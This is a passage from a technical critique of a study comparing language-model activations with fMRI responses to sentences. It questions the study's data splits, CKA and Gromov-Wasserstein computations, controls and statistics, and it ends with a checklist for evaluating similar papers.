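The pattern across layers gives some reason to suspect this. In Parra's results, all bidirectional models and most causal ones peak in the last layers. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, a 2023 survey, describes the middle layers as the usual peak. On these same data, Feghhi and colleagues found that the early and late layers of GPT2-XL did best with random splits, and the middle layers did best with whole passages held out. This isn't proof, because Parra's study and Feghhi's used different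 voxels and different ways of turning tokens into sentences. The answer may depend on whether the code shuffles the sentences before splitting them. The standard Python function for such splits keeps them in order by default, and five unshuffled blocks would break up at most four passages.

The passages cover 24 topics with three passages each, so even if whole passages were held out, a model could predict the fMRI responses to a test passage partly from the other two on the same topic. Holding out whole topics would show whether it can also predict responses to passages on new topics.

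Some of the correlation is almost certainly real. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used the same 243 sentences and held out whole passages. For each voxel, they picked the single model unit that correlated best with it on the training passages. On the held-out passages, the correlation averaged 0.071 across 12 language models. It fell to 0.052 when they randomly rotated each model's axes, so some of the resemblance depends on individual units. Rotations don't change CKA or GW, so neither can detect this.

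### Dimensionality and model class

Parra concludes from the reduction to 50 components that high dimensionality doesn't explain the correlations. The conclusion is plausible, but the reduction hardly tests it. Each voxel has its own regression, so having fewer voxels doesn't reduce overfitting in any of them. Overfitting is a risk because OPT-2.7B has 2,560 units and each training set has only about 194 sentences. Testing on held-out sentences guards against it, as long as the split is sound. A more direct test would reduce the model's activations instead, using only the training sentences to find the components.

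The ridge penalty offers little protection here. Parra used a penalty of 0.2 on standardised activations. With 194 sentences and 2,560 units, the training responses have an average sum of squares of about 2,600 along each of their main directions. The regression therefore keeps 99.99% of the unpenalised weight along such a direction, by the earlier formula.

Parra also concludes that causal models process language more like people do, because they had higher brain scores. However, Parra averaged the activations over all tokens for one class of model and used a single token for the other. Hadidi and colleagues found that this choice alone can favour one class, so the comparison needs to use the same method for both.

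### Why is CKA so high?

The CKA values of 0.61 to 0.87 are very high for a corrected score. Murphy and colleagues found only small corrected values between image networks and fMRI. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) provides a closer comparison because it uses 627 sentences from the same study, including these 243. Rahbar trained a small language model further on the sentences, but not on the brain data, and its CKA with the brain data was 0.095. The CKA between two separate halves of the participants was 0.54.

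The score of 0.54 between the two halves suggests a rough upper limit for models. A model that matched exactly what the halves share, with no noise of its own, would be expected to score about √0.54 = 0.73 with either half. Parra's highest value, for a single person, is 0.87, which is above this limit. Rahbar's scores also seem to be naive, since a shuffled copy of the brain data scored 0.20 against the original, so the corrected limit would probably be lower. Parra's larger model and more reliable voxels may explain part of the gap.

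One possible explanation is that the code computes naive CKA, although the paper describes the corrected version. With 243 sentences, 2,560 units and an assumed 2,000 voxels, random numbers would have a naive CKA of about 0.90, compared with only 0.17 if each side had 50 columns. Real responses have correlated columns, which lowers this baseline. For shuffled data to reach 0.61, the geometric mean of the two effective dimensionalities would have to be about 148, which is high given a maximum of 242.

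These figures show why the paper needed a shuffled control, which it doesn't report for CKA or GW. They don't show that Parra used the naive version, but the control would show which version was used, because shuffled scores average 0 only if they are corrected.

The printed formula also contains an error. Its denominator has HSIC(K, L) where it should have HSIC(K, K):

printed score = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, L) × HSIC(L, L)).

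For the cat, dog and truck, this gives 90/√(90 × 810) = 0.33 with the network as K, and 90/√(90 × 10) = 3 with the brain as K. The correct value is 1. The mistake is probably only a misprint. If it is also in the code, the score depends on the size of the activations, which grows from layer to layer in many transformers. CKA could then rise with depth even if the geometry stayed the same.

A correctly computed score could also be high because of one signal shared across many voxels. Suppose one signal accounts for 5% of the variance in each of 2,000 voxels, and the rest is independent noise. A model dominated by that signal would have a correlation of only 0.22 with each voxel, but its corrected CKA with the whole set would be about 0.91, because the noise averages out across voxels when CKA compares different sentences. Parra's raw correlation of 0.21 and CKA of up to 0.87 are close to these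 numbers.

Sentence length is an obvious candidate for such a signal. Feghhi and colleagues found that length was particularly important for explaining why an untrained GPT2-XL could predict responses to these 243 sentences. Parra could test this by regressing sentence length out of both response matrices and recomputing CKA. If the score stays high, the next step is to remove the strongest remaining component.

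### Does a falling GW distance show a shared shape?

The GW distance between OPT-2.7B and the brain falls with depth when positional encodings are intact. The later layers may match the brain better, or the distances between sentences within those layers may have become more equal, which lowers GW even for unrelated systems. When the encodings are zeroed, GW spikes in the inner layers, which a few outlying sentences could cause.

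The preprocessing adds another problem. Parra lists the steps as principal component analysis, standardisation, squared distances and division by the mean. If the steps were done in that order, standardisation gave every component the same variance. The weakest component then counts as much as the strongest, so the GW distance no longer compares how strongly the two systems represent each feature.

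To interpret the values, a reader would need the GW sum for random matchings of the same tables. For two unrelated Gaussian systems with 50 equally strong components, this sum would be about 0.08 with these steps, and the best matching would give a lower one. The paper doesn't report the sum for random matchings, the number of starting points for the search, or a top-1 matching rate, for which chance is 0.4%. By the earlier rule of thumb, the correlation between the model's and the brain's distances would have to exceed about 0.27 for a search to find the true matching.

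Parra concludes that the GW distances independently prove that the model and the brain share a topology. Without a chance level or a matching rate, the distances don't even establish a shared geometry.

### Are the three measures independent?

Parra computed CKA and GW only for OPT-2.7B, chosen because it had the highest brain score. We therefore can't tell from these results whether models with high brain scores generally have high CKA or low GW. We also can't tell whether the shared geometry is specific to language, because Parra didn't compute either measure for the protein models.

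An appendix on the independence of the results reports a regression with CKA and GW as predictors, but it doesn't name the outcome.

| | Coefficient | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 2.05 | 0 | 1 |
| CKA | −0.89 | −8.73 | below 0.01 |
| GW | −0.17 | −1.66 | 0.1 |

An intercept of 2.05 can't have a t-value of 0 with the reported standard error of 0.10. Most likely, Parra standardised the variables, which makes the intercept zero apart from rounding error, and the table left out a factor such as 10⁻¹⁶. If so, the standard errors and the adjusted R² of 0.71 are consistent with a regression on roughly 30 points, close to the 32 layers of OPT-2.7B.

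If the outcome is the brain score, the negative coefficient means that layers with higher CKA had lower brain scores after controlling for GW. That would be odd, because the paper describes both measures as rising with depth, and it would undermine the claim that CKA confirms the brain scores. If the outcome is something else, the table can't be used to test that claim. In either case, an R² of 0.71 suggests that the measures overlap a good deal, and neighbouring layers are too similar to count as independent data points.

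### What the protein models control for

The large gap between 0.03 and 0.23 is good evidence that training a transformer on just any kind of sequence isn't enough to predict these brain responses, but weaker evidence that the correlations are specific to human language.

Protein models have a vocabulary of letters that stand for amino acids, and Parra doesn't explain how the English sentences were converted into it. Depending on the software, lower-case letters may all become the same "unknown" symbol, and the model could barely distinguish one sentence from another. Any model given such input would score low, whatever it had learned in training. Two of the three protein models also use a different kind of positional encoding from the text models.

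An untrained copy of each text model would be a better control because it receives the same input. A model trained on computer code or on a language the readers don't know would help show which kind of training matters.

Parra reports p < 0.01 for the difference between each protein model and the weakest text model, using a paired Wilcoxon test. With six people, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.03. The independent samples in the test must therefore have been something other than people, such as layers or splits. This doesn't make the gap any smaller, but it means we can't use the p-value to judge how well the result generalises to other people.

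### What happens without positional encodings

Parra interprets the drop in scores after zeroing the positional encodings as evidence that the correlations depend on sentence structure. But the models were trained with these encodings, so zeroing them gives every layer input unlike anything in training. This may damage the representation of word meaning as well as word order.

Zeroing also removes a simple cue to sentence length. According to the appendix, all the text models add a learned vector for each position. For causal models, Parra averaged over tokens, which exposes sentence length to the regression because the average of the first 10 position vectors differs from the average of the first 16. This might be one reason causal models lost more than bidirectional ones, for which Parra used a single token. Parra's own explanation is that bidirectional models can infer positions from the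 words on both sides.

Several controls could separate these explanations:

- Measure how much worse each model gets at predicting words after the change.
- Give every token the same average position vector instead of zero, which removes order but keeps the input closer to what the model learned from.
- Shuffle the words of each sentence and leave the encodings alone, which disrupts the structure but keeps the length.
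- Add sentence length to the regression in both conditions and see how much of the drop remains.

### Which conclusions stand

The proceedings page for Parra's paper has the same abstract as the preprint, and neither that page nor Parra's website mentions a correction. The paper links to a code repository, which should show whether the splits were shuffled, which terms are in the denominator of CKA, whether the diagonal is removed, and when the components are standardised.

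| Conclusion | What the results support | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Text models predict brain responses to sentences | Yes, for these six people, but the size is uncertain | Holding out whole passages and topics, and measuring the gain over sentence length and position |
| High dimensionality doesn't explain the correlations | Plausible, but hardly tested by reducing the brain data | Reducing the model's activations within each training set |
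| CKA and GW confirm the brain scores | Not yet | Both measures for all 19 models, with shuffled controls, matching rates and a comparison between people |
| The correlations are specific to human language | Text models have much higher brain scores than three protein models | Untrained text models, and models trained on code or other languages |
| The correlations depend on positional encodings | Zeroing the encodings lowers the scores | The controls for length and general damage |
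| Causal models are more like people | They scored higher with different ways of extracting activations | The same extraction for both classes |

### A checklist for similar papers

The most important checks are 2, 4 and 5. If a paper fails any of them, its scores may be largely artefacts.

1. **Size of the data.** Note the numbers of people, stimuli, model units and voxels after every selection step. Use them to work out the naive CKA of random numbers.
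2. **Related stimuli.** Check whether stimuli come from the same passage, story or film. If they do, the training and test splits and the shuffles should keep them together.
3. **Noise ceiling.** Convert normalised scores back to raw ones. Check that the ceiling is for the same voxels and the same number of presentations.
4. **CKA version and chance level.** Find out which corrections the code applies. Look for a shuffled control that repeats any search over layers or regions.
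5. **Agreement between brains.** Compare the model's score with the score between two people or two halves of the data. Be suspicious if the model does much better.
6. **GW distance.** Look for the type of distance, the rescaling, the number of starts, the value for random matchings and the top-1 matching rate.
7. **Simple explanations.** See how well sentence length, position, word rate or image pixels do on their own, and how an untrained network does.
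8. **Dominant signals.** Check whether the score survives without the strongest component and without any single stimulus.
9. **Coverage.** Make sure that every measure includes the control models, and that the authors didn't pick the models for one measure by their scores on another.
10. **Equal treatment.** Check that all models receive suitable input and that the authors extracted activations in the same way.
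11. **Manipulations.** If the authors disabled part of a model, look for evidence that the rest still works.
12. **Independent units.** Check whether the p-values count people or models, or treat voxels and layers as if they were independent.
13. **Relevant information.** Check that the model contains the information the task requires. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* showed that a high score doesn't guarantee it.
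14. **Corrections.** Read the latest version and compare the formulas with the code.
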